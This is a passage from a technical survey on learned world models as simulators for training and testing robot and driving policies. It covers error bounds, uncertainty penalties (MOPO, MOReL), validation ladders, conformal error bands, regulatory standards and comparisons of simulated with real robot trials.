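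The simulation lemma sets a limit on this. For reality and the model to disagree that strongly, the model's errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. If Lobel and Parr's limit is ε or less, no such pair exists. Solving for the horizon at which their limit equals ε gives the longest effective horizon that is guaranteed to be safe:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

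With a tolerance of 1 and a model error δ of 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, and the safe horizon H is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001, the square root is 200 and H = 101. Cutting the model error a hundredfold therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold.

The horizon grows this slowly partly because the tolerated loss is fixed at 1, which is about 9% of a maximum of 11 but only about 1% of a maximum of 101. If the user instead tolerates a loss of one tenth of the maximum, the same formula gives about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,112 for δ = 0.0001, so the horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy.

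The formula is exact for the worst case, since for some models a reversal larger than ε appears as soon as the horizon exceeds H. Its main difficulty, like the lemma's, is that δ is usually unknown. For the learned bank, with δ = 1, the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is two steps. The formula is more useful for showing how accuracy and horizon trade off than for setting a real simulator's horizon. The usable horizon of a driving model, for instance, has to be measured.

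### Why a reversal need not do harm

The theorem establishes that a reversed pair exists among the policies, but training could still miss it. Both policies might be poor ones that training soon abandons, or the real difference between them might be negligible. According to the paper, small, rare reversals are unlikely to raise meaningful safety concerns.

In some experiments, researchers looked for exploitation and found little. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on short predictions from a learned model. The policy's returns in the model were highly correlated with its returns in the original environment. Across their tasks, the model tended to underestimate the policy's returns, whereas exploitation would have produced overestimates. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a similarly small gap between model and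 environment when swinging up a jointed pendulum, and attributes it to short predictions and replanning at every step. Both studies used a hand-written physics simulator as the real environment, which is easier to model than a physical robot.

The amount of training also matters. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, trained policies for four simulated robots in a learned model without any safeguard. At first the policies became about as good as those of earlier methods, but after a few hundred steps of policy improvement, the real performance of three of the robots could drop quickly. Stopping early would have avoided much of the damage, but knowing when to stop would have required testing in the real environment.

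The theorem rules out a general assurance that a model will be accurate enough however much optimisation is applied. It can't predict whether a particular training run will fail, and a successful run doesn't show that a longer one would be safe.

### Short rollouts from real states

Janner and colleagues' method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), limits how far errors can grow. The world model starts from a state the agent has really visited, predicts a few steps under the current policy, and then starts again from another real state. Many short predictions thus cover a long task. The agent also keeps acting in the real environment, and the model keeps training on the results.

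On Ant, a four-legged simulated robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance that a leading method without a world model reached after 3 million. On Hopper, the best schedule gradually lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15, though a fixed length of 1 kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, but these trained a worse policy than short ones did. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

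Janner and colleagues first assumed the worst case for how quickly a model's errors grow as the policy changes. Under that assumption, the best rollout length was zero, so there was no reason to use the model. They then measured this growth and found that it was slower for models trained on more data. When they used the measured rate in their analysis, short rollouts became worthwhile.

The drawback is a short planning horizon. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a planner that simulates several courses of action and picks the one that ends closest to a goal.

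| Imagined steps | Success without seeing real outcomes | Success with a new observation after each action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 30% |
| 30 | 36% | 52% |

The longer rollouts accumulated more error and took six times as much computation, but they did better because a five-step rollout seldom gets near a distant goal. Observing the real outcome corrects the current state but does not increase the number of steps the planner predicts. Short rollouts limit MBPO less because it also learns to estimate the rewards beyond the end of each rollout, though that estimate can be wrong too.

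Short rollouts also need real states to start from. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that practical versions of MBPO often train on 5 to 20 times as much simulated as real data, and describes the real data as essential for countering the model's bias. Short rollouts can't be used to test a complete task inside the simulator, because the test itself is a long rollout.

### Disagreement between several models

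Another defence is to train several world models on the same records, each with different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree where records are plentiful and differ where records are scarce, because each model fills the gap in its own way. MBPO picks one of its models at random for every prediction, so a policy can't rely on a mistake that only one of them makes.

Kidambi and colleagues' method, MOReL, uses disagreement between models as a warning. For each pair of state and action, it compares the predictions of four models and takes the largest distance between any two. If that distance exceeds a threshold, MOReL treats the pair as unknown.

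This takes several times as much training, which matters little for a simulated one-legged robot but a lot for a video model with billions of parameters. The warning also fails when all the models make the same mistake. If the bank's logs never show the receiving account after a transfer, four networks might all predict that its balance stays at 50. Their predictions would match, so the policy would receive no warning.

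### Penalties for uncertainty

When an agent can't collect new data, for instance because its only source is a hospital's past records, it has no way to detect the model's errors by trying out its policy. Yu et al. and Kidambi et al. proposed similar solutions in the same month of 2020. Both methods lower the simulated reward wherever the model may be unreliable.

In Yu and colleagues' method, MOPO, the policy trains on the reward

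r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action and λ sets the size of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error, the penalised value of a policy in the model can't exceed its real value, so exploitation can't inflate the score. The theory calls for a severe penalty. With an effective horizon of 100 steps and rewards of at most 1, a 1% error costs 0.99, nearly everything that a step can earn.

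In practice, nobody has a u that meets this condition. Each of Yu and colleagues' models outputs an uncertainty estimate with its prediction, and they used the largest of these estimates as u. They acknowledged that this choice has no theoretical guarantee and left λ for the user to tune.

MOReL replaces the gradual penalty with a state called HALT. When a policy enters an unknown region, the simulated run moves to HALT, stays there and collects a large negative reward. Yu and colleagues argue that their gradual penalty lets a policy take a few risky steps and return to familiar ground. Kidambi and colleagues proved that a policy's value in MOReL's pessimistic model is approximately a lower bound on its real value, provided that the detector of unknown regions is reliable. In their experiments, the simulated value never substantially exceeded the real one.

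The table compares the methods on four sets of recorded robot movements. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. "Mixed" data include everything recorded while a policy trained up to a certain level, and half of the "medium-expert" data come from a fully trained policy.

| Robot and data | Copying the recorded actions | Learned model, no penalty (MBPO) | MOPO | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
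| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Hopper, mixed | 11.8 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 6.4 | 7.6 | 44.6 | 95.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 | 108.7 |

MOPO's penalty raised the average score on 11 of the 12 data sets that Yu and colleagues tested, though many of the scores varied widely between runs. On the twelfth, Hopper with medium-expert data, the penalty cut the score by more than half, and copying the recorded actions would have worked far better than the method with or without the penalty. A penalty can apparently keep a policy away from good behaviour as well as from errors.

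Penalising a policy for actions whose outcomes the model is unsure of doesn't always confine the policy to what the records contain. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated two-legged robot running and changed the reward so that it also counted jumping. The best recorded run scored 1,809 points under the new reward. MBPO, which trains a policy in a learned model without the penalty, scored 2,971, and MOPO, which adds the penalty, scored 4,017.

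No penalty can make up for missing data. When Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on data from random movements instead of data from a partly trained policy, its return fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on the Hopper task and from 3,663 to 1,001 on the Ant task. They also proved that, in the worst case, every method restricted to a fixed dataset loses performance when the dataset leaves out what the best policy does.

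Later work has applied the idea to physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a separate network to estimate how unreliable each simulated run is, then gives unreliable runs less influence on the policy. The network was trained on three hand-picked signs of error, such as inconsistent depth, so it may miss other kinds of error. Some researchers question whether explicit caution is necessary. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead combines long rollouts with a Bayesian treatment of uncertainty.

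### Fresh real data

Short rollouts and penalties are meant to keep the policy away from the model's errors, but they don't correct them. New data from the real system can, particularly if it comes from the current policy, which tends to visit the states where it exploits those errors. If a controller has learned to sidestep because this extinguishes fireballs in the model, a few real games will contain that sidestep followed by a hit, and the next version of the model can learn from them. Ha and Schmidhuber outlined such a loop in 2018: act in the real environment, retrain the model on the new records, retrain the policy in the model, and repeat.

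This loop has become common in robotics. Researchers now use learned video models to improve vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *WoVR* (2026) criticises earlier methods for treating the world model as a drop-in simulator even though policies can exploit its accumulated errors. Its successor, *WoVR+* (2026), notes that a policy's actions drift away from the world model's training data as the policy trains. This probably happened in *ScienceWorld* too. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a system, World-VLA-Loop, that addresses this drift by feeding the updated policy's runs back into the model.

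*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* tested the effect of fresh data in the ten-hero game by changing only the world model and keeping the policy's training method the same. When the world model had trained on new real games, the resulting policy's win rate in real games was 9.2 percentage points higher (uncertainty range 3.5 to 14.7) than when it had not.

Correcting a learned simulator requires more of the real data it was supposed to save. Another thousand games take little more than computing time, but another thousand attempts by a robot take days and can break things. One round of correction is seldom enough, because a policy trained in the corrected model may exploit a different error, which will appear in the data only after the policy has acted on it in the real system.

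## Validating the simulator itself against ground truth

Engineers can use real data to correct a learned simulator, and also to check how far to trust it before anyone uses it. A test inside a simulator produces a *verdict* on a policy, for example that a car's driving software avoided a pedestrian. In conventional testing, engineers use a trusted simulator to judge an untrusted policy. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that a learned simulator is itself an unverified product of training, so someone has to test it before its verdicts can count as evidence.

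### What each test can prove

Visual realism is the weakest evidence. Its usual measure, the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), comes from passing real and generated clips through a network that converts each clip into a list of numbers, then comparing the two collections. If each clip had only one number, with averages m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the distance would be

(m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²

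A lower Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) means that the generated clips, as a group, more closely resemble real footage. It doesn't measure how the simulated world responds to a policy, because the calculation never pairs a clip with the command that produced it. If someone shuffled the steering commands among the generated clips, so that "turn left" was attached to a right turn, the FVD would stay the same. Oefinger and colleagues cite a test of path planning for legged robots in which the best video model scored 0.341 out of 1 despite producing convincing footage.

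Next-step accuracy is better evidence because it compares each prediction with what followed the action, but the average depends heavily on which actions are in the test set. If 95 of every 100 calls to a bank only read a balance, a network that never changes a balance gets 95% of them right. A high score shows that the model is usually right about one step when it is given a true history and an action of a kind common in the logs. For simulated software, testers can go further and compare the stored data with the results of running the real code.

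To test how the simulator responds to actions, a tester starts it many times from the same moment and varies only the command. Wang and colleagues list inconsistent results from identical actions among the known faults of world models, so each command needs several runs. The simulator passes if different commands lead to different outcomes, even if those outcomes are wrong, as with a simulated car that turns twice as sharply as the real one.

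For long rollouts, the tester supplies a recorded series of actions, lets the simulator run on its own output, and measures the error after one second, two seconds and so on. The best quantity to measure is the one the verdict will depend on, such as the distance between two cars, because pixels can differ for harmless reasons, as they did when GameNGen was compared with *Doom*. A pass shows that errors stay within a chosen tolerance up to a certain time, for action series like the recorded ones.

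The hardest test uses conditions outside the training data. The tester has to withhold some data on purpose, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones, or collect new measurements. Accurate predictions are strong evidence, but only for the kind of novelty tested. Sun and colleagues' networks transferred what they had learned about strong storms from one ocean to another, so a test on one unfamiliar ocean would have shown little about their accuracy on storms stronger than any in the data. A simulator can also pass by detecting that an input is unfamiliar and returning no prediction.

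### Actions that nobody recorded

Developers normally set aside part of their logs for testing. These logs come from the same drivers or robots as the training logs, so they contain the same actions in the same proportions.

Suppose the recorded drivers brake hard at one time step in 1,000, and a model predicts every hard braking wrongly and everything else correctly. Its accuracy on held-out logs is 99.9%, and a much larger test set from the same drivers would give the same figure. But if a new driving policy brakes hard at one step in ten, the model will be wrong at one step in ten.

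Oefinger and colleagues call this the *action-coverage gap*. A world model learns p(o′ | o, a), the probability of the next observation given the current one and the action, and this estimate is reliable only for observation-action pairs in the logs. Statisticians call the problem off-policy evaluation: estimating how well one policy would do from records of another, which works only where the two policies overlap.

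Recorded actions also depend on the situation in which they were taken. Drivers usually brake because something ahead has slowed down, so a network can learn that braking and slow traffic go together. If a policy then brakes on an empty road, the network might generate a slow car. GameNGen's network has the same fault when it draws an enemy because the player keeps firing at nothing.

More varied data help. Random play and random walks provided such data in the *Doom* and taxi experiments, but a company can't drive a car randomly through traffic. *DreamTrue* (2026), a world model for robots, is instead trained further on actions that the recorded robot did not take. No recording can show what would have followed, so a second learned model rates the generated videos. That model works only from images, and the paper acknowledges that it may reward an interaction that looks plausible but is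 physically wrong, especially when something blocks the view. The extra training may improve the simulator, but these ratings can't replace real measurements for validating it.

Engineers can measure some of the gap between a generative world model and reality by performing an unusual manoeuvre on a test track, recording it and comparing it with the model's prediction, but they can't record every action in every situation. Oefinger and colleagues call the gap immeasurable because the model produces futures for which no recording exists. That claim is too strong, since their own proposal relies on comparisons of this kind. The lack of recordings is a smaller problem for simulators that rebuild a recorded street as a three-dimensional scene, because their errors are mostly in appearance, which developers can partly measure against the original recording.

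### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich propose five levels that a learned simulator should pass in order. They designed the levels for video models in any area of robotics and worked them out in detail for driving.

| Level | What the developers must show | What a user may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video is coherent and stable | Nothing about any policy |
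| L1, action-robust | Different commands lead to correspondingly different rollouts | The simulated world responds to the policy |
| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions match reality within declared conditions and a declared rollout length, and the simulator detects and refuses inputs outside them | Verdicts are valid inside the declared limits |
| L3, failure-attributable | A method, calibrated on real failures, separates the simulator's errors from the policy's | Failures at or beyond the limits can be explained, though verdicts beyond them still don't count |
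| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Simulated and real outcomes correlate inside the limits | Verdicts inside the limits count as safety evidence |

The ladder adapts two older ideas. One comes from verification, validation and accreditation, a procedure in which an organisation formally accepts a simulation for a stated purpose. Accreditors require only enough accuracy for that purpose. Oefinger and colleagues reason that if the purpose is to judge a policy, what matters is the simulator's accuracy about the actions that policy will choose.

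The other idea, declaring limits, comes from road-vehicle standards. A standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", known as SOTIF, covers dangers that arise without any equipment fault, such as when low sun dazzles a working camera. Related standards require the makers of a driving system to define where it may operate, such as on motorways in dry weather. Engineers choose those limits when they design the system, but a learned simulator's limits depend on its training data, so its developers have to find them by measurement. A simulator's *operating envelope* is the declared range of conditions, actions and rollout lengths within which people may rely on it.

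L3 requires separating a simulator's errors from a policy's, which is difficult in practice. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to track this. A tester who requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may get a daytime scene with no pedestrian, and a crash in that scene is not evidence about crossings at night. The method therefore keeps separate counts of the conditions that the tester requested, those that occurred, and those that occurred in runs with valid evidence. Duplicates and failures caused by the simulator don't count as valid. In a trial with two driving policies and DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images, 304 of 360 runs produced all the requested evidence and the other 56 produced only part of it. On a separate set of routes, 74 of 80 runs produced all of it.

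Cui and colleagues also propose that testing can stop once recent runs have added little new valid coverage and few new kinds of valid failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, and simulator faults remain rare. But the method still needs a person or a fixed rule to decide whether each crash was genuine, and it does not make that decision easier. In a simulator of ordinary software, the tester can check a crash by repeating the agent's commands in the real program.

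Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established that the ladder's levels are sufficient or in the right order. The top two levels seem separable, because a simulator's results could agree closely with real ones even if testers couldn't explain the remaining failures, as often happens in weather forecasting. Such a simulator would fail L3 and so could not reach L4, although its record of agreement might be a better reason to trust it than any attribution method.

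### A trial with Vista and Epona

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two public driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. Both generate video of the view from a car following a given path. They used 400 starting clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres such as curving left, stopping or driving at constant speed. A separate network from the ACT-Bench benchmark then classified the car's manoeuvre in each generated video and estimated its path.

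They first checked this measuring network on real clips. Its paths were off by 0.77 metres on average, and it identified manoeuvres correctly about 94% of the time. They also reproduced ACT-Bench's own result when they scored the Vista videos it had published.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Video score, FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD variant more sensitive to motion faults (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
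| Share of rollouts with the commanded manoeuvre (chance is 0.125) | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of rollouts ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Longest time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista made better-looking video than Epona but followed commands less well. Its FVD was only about 5% better, but it also scored clearly better on the variant that is more sensitive to motion faults. A developer who chose a test simulator by its images would have picked the one that follows commands less well. Two models are too few to show how often this happens, but Jain and Wu's comparison of eight video models points the same way.

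Both models passed L1, because the rule requires only that a model perform the commanded manoeuvre significantly more often than chance. Vista passed even though it performed the wrong manoeuvre about two-thirds of the time. Both models did poorly when the car had to start or stop, which is a serious weakness in a simulator for testing whether driving software brakes in time.

The time limits in the last row are also generous. Oefinger and colleagues chose 1.8 metres because it is half the width of an American lane, but a car whose centre is 1.8 metres off to the side is already straddling the line. The limit also applies to the average error over the whole period and all 400 clips. That average grew roughly in proportion to time, at 0.53 metres per second for Epona, which makes the error at the last moment about twice the average. After 3.2 seconds, Epona's car would typically be about 3.4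 metres from where it should be, though part of that distance may lie along the road instead of across it. With a looser limit of 3 metres, Vista stayed within the limit for 2.8 seconds and Epona for the whole measured period, so the two models rank the same under both limits.

The trial ended partway through L2. Oefinger and colleagues compared each path with the command, not with the motion of a real car. If a policy commands a sharp turn on ice, a real car slides, so a simulator that follows the command perfectly is wrong. They did not test whether either model can detect and refuse unfamiliar inputs, whether anyone can separate its errors from a policy's, or whether its evaluations of policies match results on the road. The comparison between Vista and Epona was also slightly uneven, because they used published videos for Vista but generated Epona's themselves, with software that translated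 the commands into Epona's format.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

To refuse an unfamiliar input, a simulator needs *out-of-distribution detection*, a way to recognise that the input is unfamiliar. One signal is disagreement between several models. A single model can also learn to estimate its own uncertainty. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) tested a video model of this second kind on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, using 50 recorded movements in five settings. The model's uncertainty rose under unfamiliar lighting and as the arm approached an object the model had never seen, such as a skeleton. The method also marked which parts of the picture were doubtful.

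One way to set a threshold for an uncertainty signal is to measure the signal on many familiar inputs and choose the level that 95% of them stay below. The simulator will then wrongly refuse about 5% of familiar inputs. This method does not guarantee that the simulator will catch any particular share of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody can collect a representative sample of them. According to Oefinger and colleagues, no method yet defines a training envelope and reliably detects departures from it across different kinds of robot.

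### A calibrated error band

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to put a band around each new prediction, with a stated chance that the true value falls inside. It requires no knowledge of how the model works.

Suppose a driving simulator predicts where a car will be one second later. A tester compares 99 predictions with real measurements not used in training. In 90 of these cases the car brakes gently, and the largest error is 0.5 metres. In the other 9 it brakes hard, and the errors are 1.2, 1.3 and so on up to 2.0 metres. For a 90% band, the tester sorts the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest, which is 0.5 metres. The tester then applies a band of 0.5 metres either way to every later prediction.

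If the next case comes from the same source as the first 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 90% chance of landing in one of the lowest 90.

This is an average over all cases. In the example, the band contains almost every case of gentle braking and no cases of hard braking. If a new policy brakes hard half the time, only about 50% of its cases will fall inside the band, even though the car, the road and the network have not changed.

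Reweighting can repair the band. Each recorded error receives the weight

w = share of such cases under the new policy / share in the records

This weight is 0.5 / (9/99) = 5.5 for hard braking and 0.5 / (90/99) = 0.55 for gentle braking. The tester then finds the error below which 90% of the total weight lies. As a precaution, the tester includes the new case in the calculation, with its own weight and an infinite error. The band widens to 1.9 metres for gentle braking and 2.0 metres for hard braking, which is much less precise but reflects the uncertainty under the new policy.

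*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) tested this on a published world model, using 192 recorded steps of a real robot arm picking, pushing and folding. They set 90% bands from samples in which small movements were common, then checked them on samples in which large movements were common. The model's errors were generally bigger for large movements. The first column of the table gives the share of probability that differs between the two kinds of sample, and the last gives the number of equally weighted records equivalent to the 500 reweighted ones.

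| Difference between samples | Coverage, ordinary band | Coverage, reweighted band | Effective number of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 25% | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 46% | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 64% | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The reweighting method estimated how much more common each movement had become by training a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of sample. This requires the new policy's situations and actions but not their outcomes, so a tester could correct the band before the new policy's results come in. However, a few records have a large influence on the result. When Mittal and Gupta capped the weights at 5 to reduce this effect, coverage in the last row fell to 83.8%.

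The experiment favoured the method because the samples differed only in the size of the movements, and the classifier received exactly that number. In a real deployment, whole camera images may differ. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that such ratios are hard to estimate, especially for data with many dimensions, and that this has held back the practical use of conformal methods when conditions change. Mittal and Gupta also measured errors in the model's latent code, so their bands don't translate into centimetres.

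Reweighting can't close the action-coverage gap. If the records contain no hard braking, its share is zero, and calculating its weight would require dividing by zero. The guarantee also assumes that the same action in the same situation still has the same range of outcomes, which is no longer true if the robot gets a heavier arm.

Finally, the guarantee covers one step at a time. With 90% bands, each of ten steps has a 10% chance of a miss, and if the misses fall in different runs, every run could contain one. Using 99% bands would ensure that at least 90% of ten-step runs stay inside the bands at every step, but these bands are wider and need more records. The tester would also have to collect the errors for each step from rollouts rather than from predictions that start from true histories.

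### What standards and regulators require

European law already sets conditions for simulation evidence about driverless cars. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and sets requirements for "any simulation model or virtual toolchain" that a manufacturer uses to validate such a vehicle. These include learned simulators, though the requirements don't address their particular weaknesses.

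Under this regulation, the assessment must end by defining the range of conditions in which the simulator may support an approval. The manufacturer must document its validation data, show that they cover the functions being simulated, and justify how much disagreement between simulation and reality it tolerates. It must keep every version of the simulator that produced data for certification. If a model involves chance, the manufacturer must describe how much its results vary and be able to rerun it deterministically.

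The developers of a learned simulator could meet most of these conditions. They can make runs repeatable, though each retrained version would need fresh validation. The much harder condition is that the manufacturer must choose enough validation scenarios that the simulator will perform the same way in other scenarios. A physics-based simulator at least applies the same equations in those other scenarios, but learned models often fail outside familiar conditions, as they did with moving balls, taxi routes and strong storms.

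The UN adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on June 24, 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. Two weeks before the adoption, a proposal from UNECE, the UN commission that prepares vehicle regulations, suggested adding a paragraph that would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations (*Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139*, 2026).

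On October 7, 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, a method for judging such tools. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. Assessors examine how well the environment performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it. The results can support an application under the UN regulation but do not replace the regulation's requirements.

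It is unclear how this standard would treat a world model. According to ISO (2026), its scope covers whole test environments but excludes the validation of individual simulation models, such as models of a sensor or of a vehicle's motion. In a conventional simulator these are separate components, and engineers can validate each by other means. A single network that generates the entire camera view replaces the sensor, vehicle and traffic models, so an assessor has no separate parts to examine. A policy manager at Wayve, a British self-driving company that contributed to the standard, told Highways News that the company looks forward to the standard being extended to the latest simulation methods.

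The FDA's *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) applies to models built from physics, known mechanisms or other first principles. It does not apply to standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. CEN's *Railway applications*, a draft European standard on the credibility of simulation, mentions artificial intelligence among technologies that can bring their own risks.

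Oefinger and colleagues concluded in 2026 that every existing accreditation procedure assumes a classical, physics-based simulator and that nobody had applied such a procedure to a generative world model. The standard that ISO published later that year does not clearly change this. A manufacturer that wants to submit verdicts from a learned simulator must therefore work out what evidence would be enough and persuade the authority to agree.

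## Testing robots, vehicles and AI agents inside learned simulators

The most persuasive evidence for a learned simulator would be a record of its results matching real-world results. Robotics has the best such record because researchers can run the same policies in a generated scene and on a physical robot. They also have good reason to want a substitute for real trials, because each one needs a robot and a person to put the objects back afterwards.

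### How a robot policy takes the test

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) described the basic procedure and introduced a system called WorldGym. The policy chooses each action from the latest picture in a world model's rollout, and a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. WorldGym's scores tended to be too low for familiar actions and too high for unfamiliar ones, but they ranked the policies in the right order.

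*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used the same loop on a larger scale. Each test starts from real pictures of a robot arm and its surroundings, taken by two fixed cameras and one on the robot's wrist. The policy receives the pictures and a text instruction, and outputs speeds for the arm's joints. Ordinary software uses these speeds to calculate where the gripper should be, and the world model draws the next frames from that position. The loop runs for 30 simulated seconds. The world model never receives the instruction, so it can't draw a success merely because the text described one.

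The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, receives one frame per second. WorldGym's judge could only rate an attempt as a success or a failure, which Jeon and colleagues consider unfair to the policy. If a cup vanishes from the video after the robot has picked it up correctly, the policy fails the test because of the world model's error. Jeon and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o a scale with partial credit.

| Score | What the judge sees |
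|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task |
| 4 | The robot handles the right object but doesn't finish, or the simulation breaks down while it is handling the object |
| 3 | The simulation breaks down at the moment of contact |
| 2 | The robot moves close to the object without handling it |
| 1 | The simulation breaks down while the robot approaches |
| 0 | Anything else |

The scale involves some guesswork. A policy scores higher when the simulation breaks down as the robot makes contact than when the simulation is flawless but the robot only hovers beside the object, although the first robot might have missed its grasp in reality. That may be reasonable for ranking policies, but an average score of 3 can't be converted into a success rate.

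### Close agreement with real trials

Jeon and colleagues compared their results with RoboArena, a benchmark for which several institutions run the same policies on real robots. They tested eight policies in 4,186 generated runs, which took 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line. The correlation depends on how they scored the runs and which model judged them.

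| Measure taken from the generated runs | Correlation, GPT-4o as judge | Correlation, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average score from 0 to 5 | 0.989 | 0.944 |
| Share of runs judged successful | 0.901 | 0.876 |

Eight policies is a small sample for estimating a correlation. By a standard approximation, the 95% uncertainty range is about 0.94 to almost 1 for the correlation of 0.989, and about 0.54 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.901. The simulator clearly separates strong policies from weak ones, but the evidence that its plain success rates closely follow real-world results is much weaker.

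Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, reported similar agreement in October with a model called HF-WM. Their comparison covered six policies from RoboArena and 90 sessions that all six had attempted, for a total of 540 evaluations. GPT-5 judged the generated videos. The simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.41 percentage points. The simulated ranking matched the real one except that it tied two policies whose real results differed by a single success.

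This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone, because the success rates themselves agree. But HF-WM predicted each session from the first picture and the complete list of actions the policy had taken in the real session, without running the policy. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* distinguishes prediction from given actions from closed-loop interaction, in which a policy responds to each new prediction. A policy that never sees the generated pictures can't be misled by them, so one source of growing error is missing. The recorded actions can also reveal the outcome. If the arm goes back for a second attempt, the first grasp probably failed, and a world model could learn to use that clue. The method also requires real trials to have been run already, so this experiment tests HF-WM's predictions but does not yet replace any trials.

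Jeon and colleagues also tried their simulator on settings where few people could test a robot. They used an image editor to turn laboratory scenes into eight such settings, including a spacecraft, an underwater station and a mine tunnel, and kept 746 usable starting images. The policies' scores in these settings had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. This shows that the ranking stays much the same when the scenery changes. It is weak evidence of how the policies would perform in a real spacecraft, because the real results came from ordinary rooms. A world model that drew a spacecraft's walls but let objects fall as they do on Earth would produce the same high correlation.

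### Wrong rankings and imaginary grasps

Jain, Zhang and colleagues had reached a less favourable conclusion about video models in *PolaRiS* (December 2025). They set up six real scenes at two universities, with tasks such as stacking blocks and putting a cup on a cutting board, and ran each policy 20 times per scene. They then ran the policies in Ctrl-World, an open video model, and had people score the results. Ctrl-World often hallucinated heavily when the robot touched an object, so the videos were hard to score and the policies were ranked in the wrong order.

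Jain and colleagues measured the ranking errors with the *mean maximum rank violation*. A policy's violation is the largest real difference in score between it and any policy that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. The measure is the average violation over all policies. Suppose three policies really score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a simulator swaps the last two. The violations are 0, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.2. Ctrl-World's value was 0.22, and HF-WM's in the later test was 0.002.

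The later results may be better partly because the models improved, but the number of scenes probably matters too. Jeon and colleagues found that their correlation rose as they added trials covering more tasks and places, so errors in individual scenes can cancel out in a large average. A company that wants to know which policy works best in its own warehouse can't rely on that cancellation.

Jain and colleagues' own system, PolaRiS, combines learned appearance with hand-written physics. The user films a room for a few minutes, software rebuilds it as a three-dimensional scene, and a conventional physics engine computes all motion and contact. Across the six scenes, scores in PolaRiS had an average correlation of 0.9 with real-world scores, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. However, the policies were sensitive to slight differences between the rebuilt pictures and real ones. Performance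 fell by about 25% when a real arm moved but the policy saw simulated pictures, and it did not fall when the motion was simulated and the pictures were real. Jain and colleagues therefore trained every policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations before testing it, so the policy they tested was not quite the one a user would deploy.

A hand-written simulator can also rank policies poorly. When Jain and colleagues tested the same policies in Libero, a popular conventional benchmark, nearly all of them succeeded 90% to 95% of the time, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. RoboWorld's generated scenes look like a clear improvement on Libero.

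*DreamTrue* shows where video models go wrong, using 240 runs by four policies on three two-armed tasks, such as handing over a block. As in the HF-WM test, the world models received recorded actions. People judged whether the task succeeded in each video without knowing which model had made it.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes shown as successes | 83 of 96 | 85 of 96 |
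| Real failures shown as successes | 26 of 144 | 12 of 144 |
| Average error in success rate, over 24 groups of 10 runs | 12.9 points | 7.1 points |
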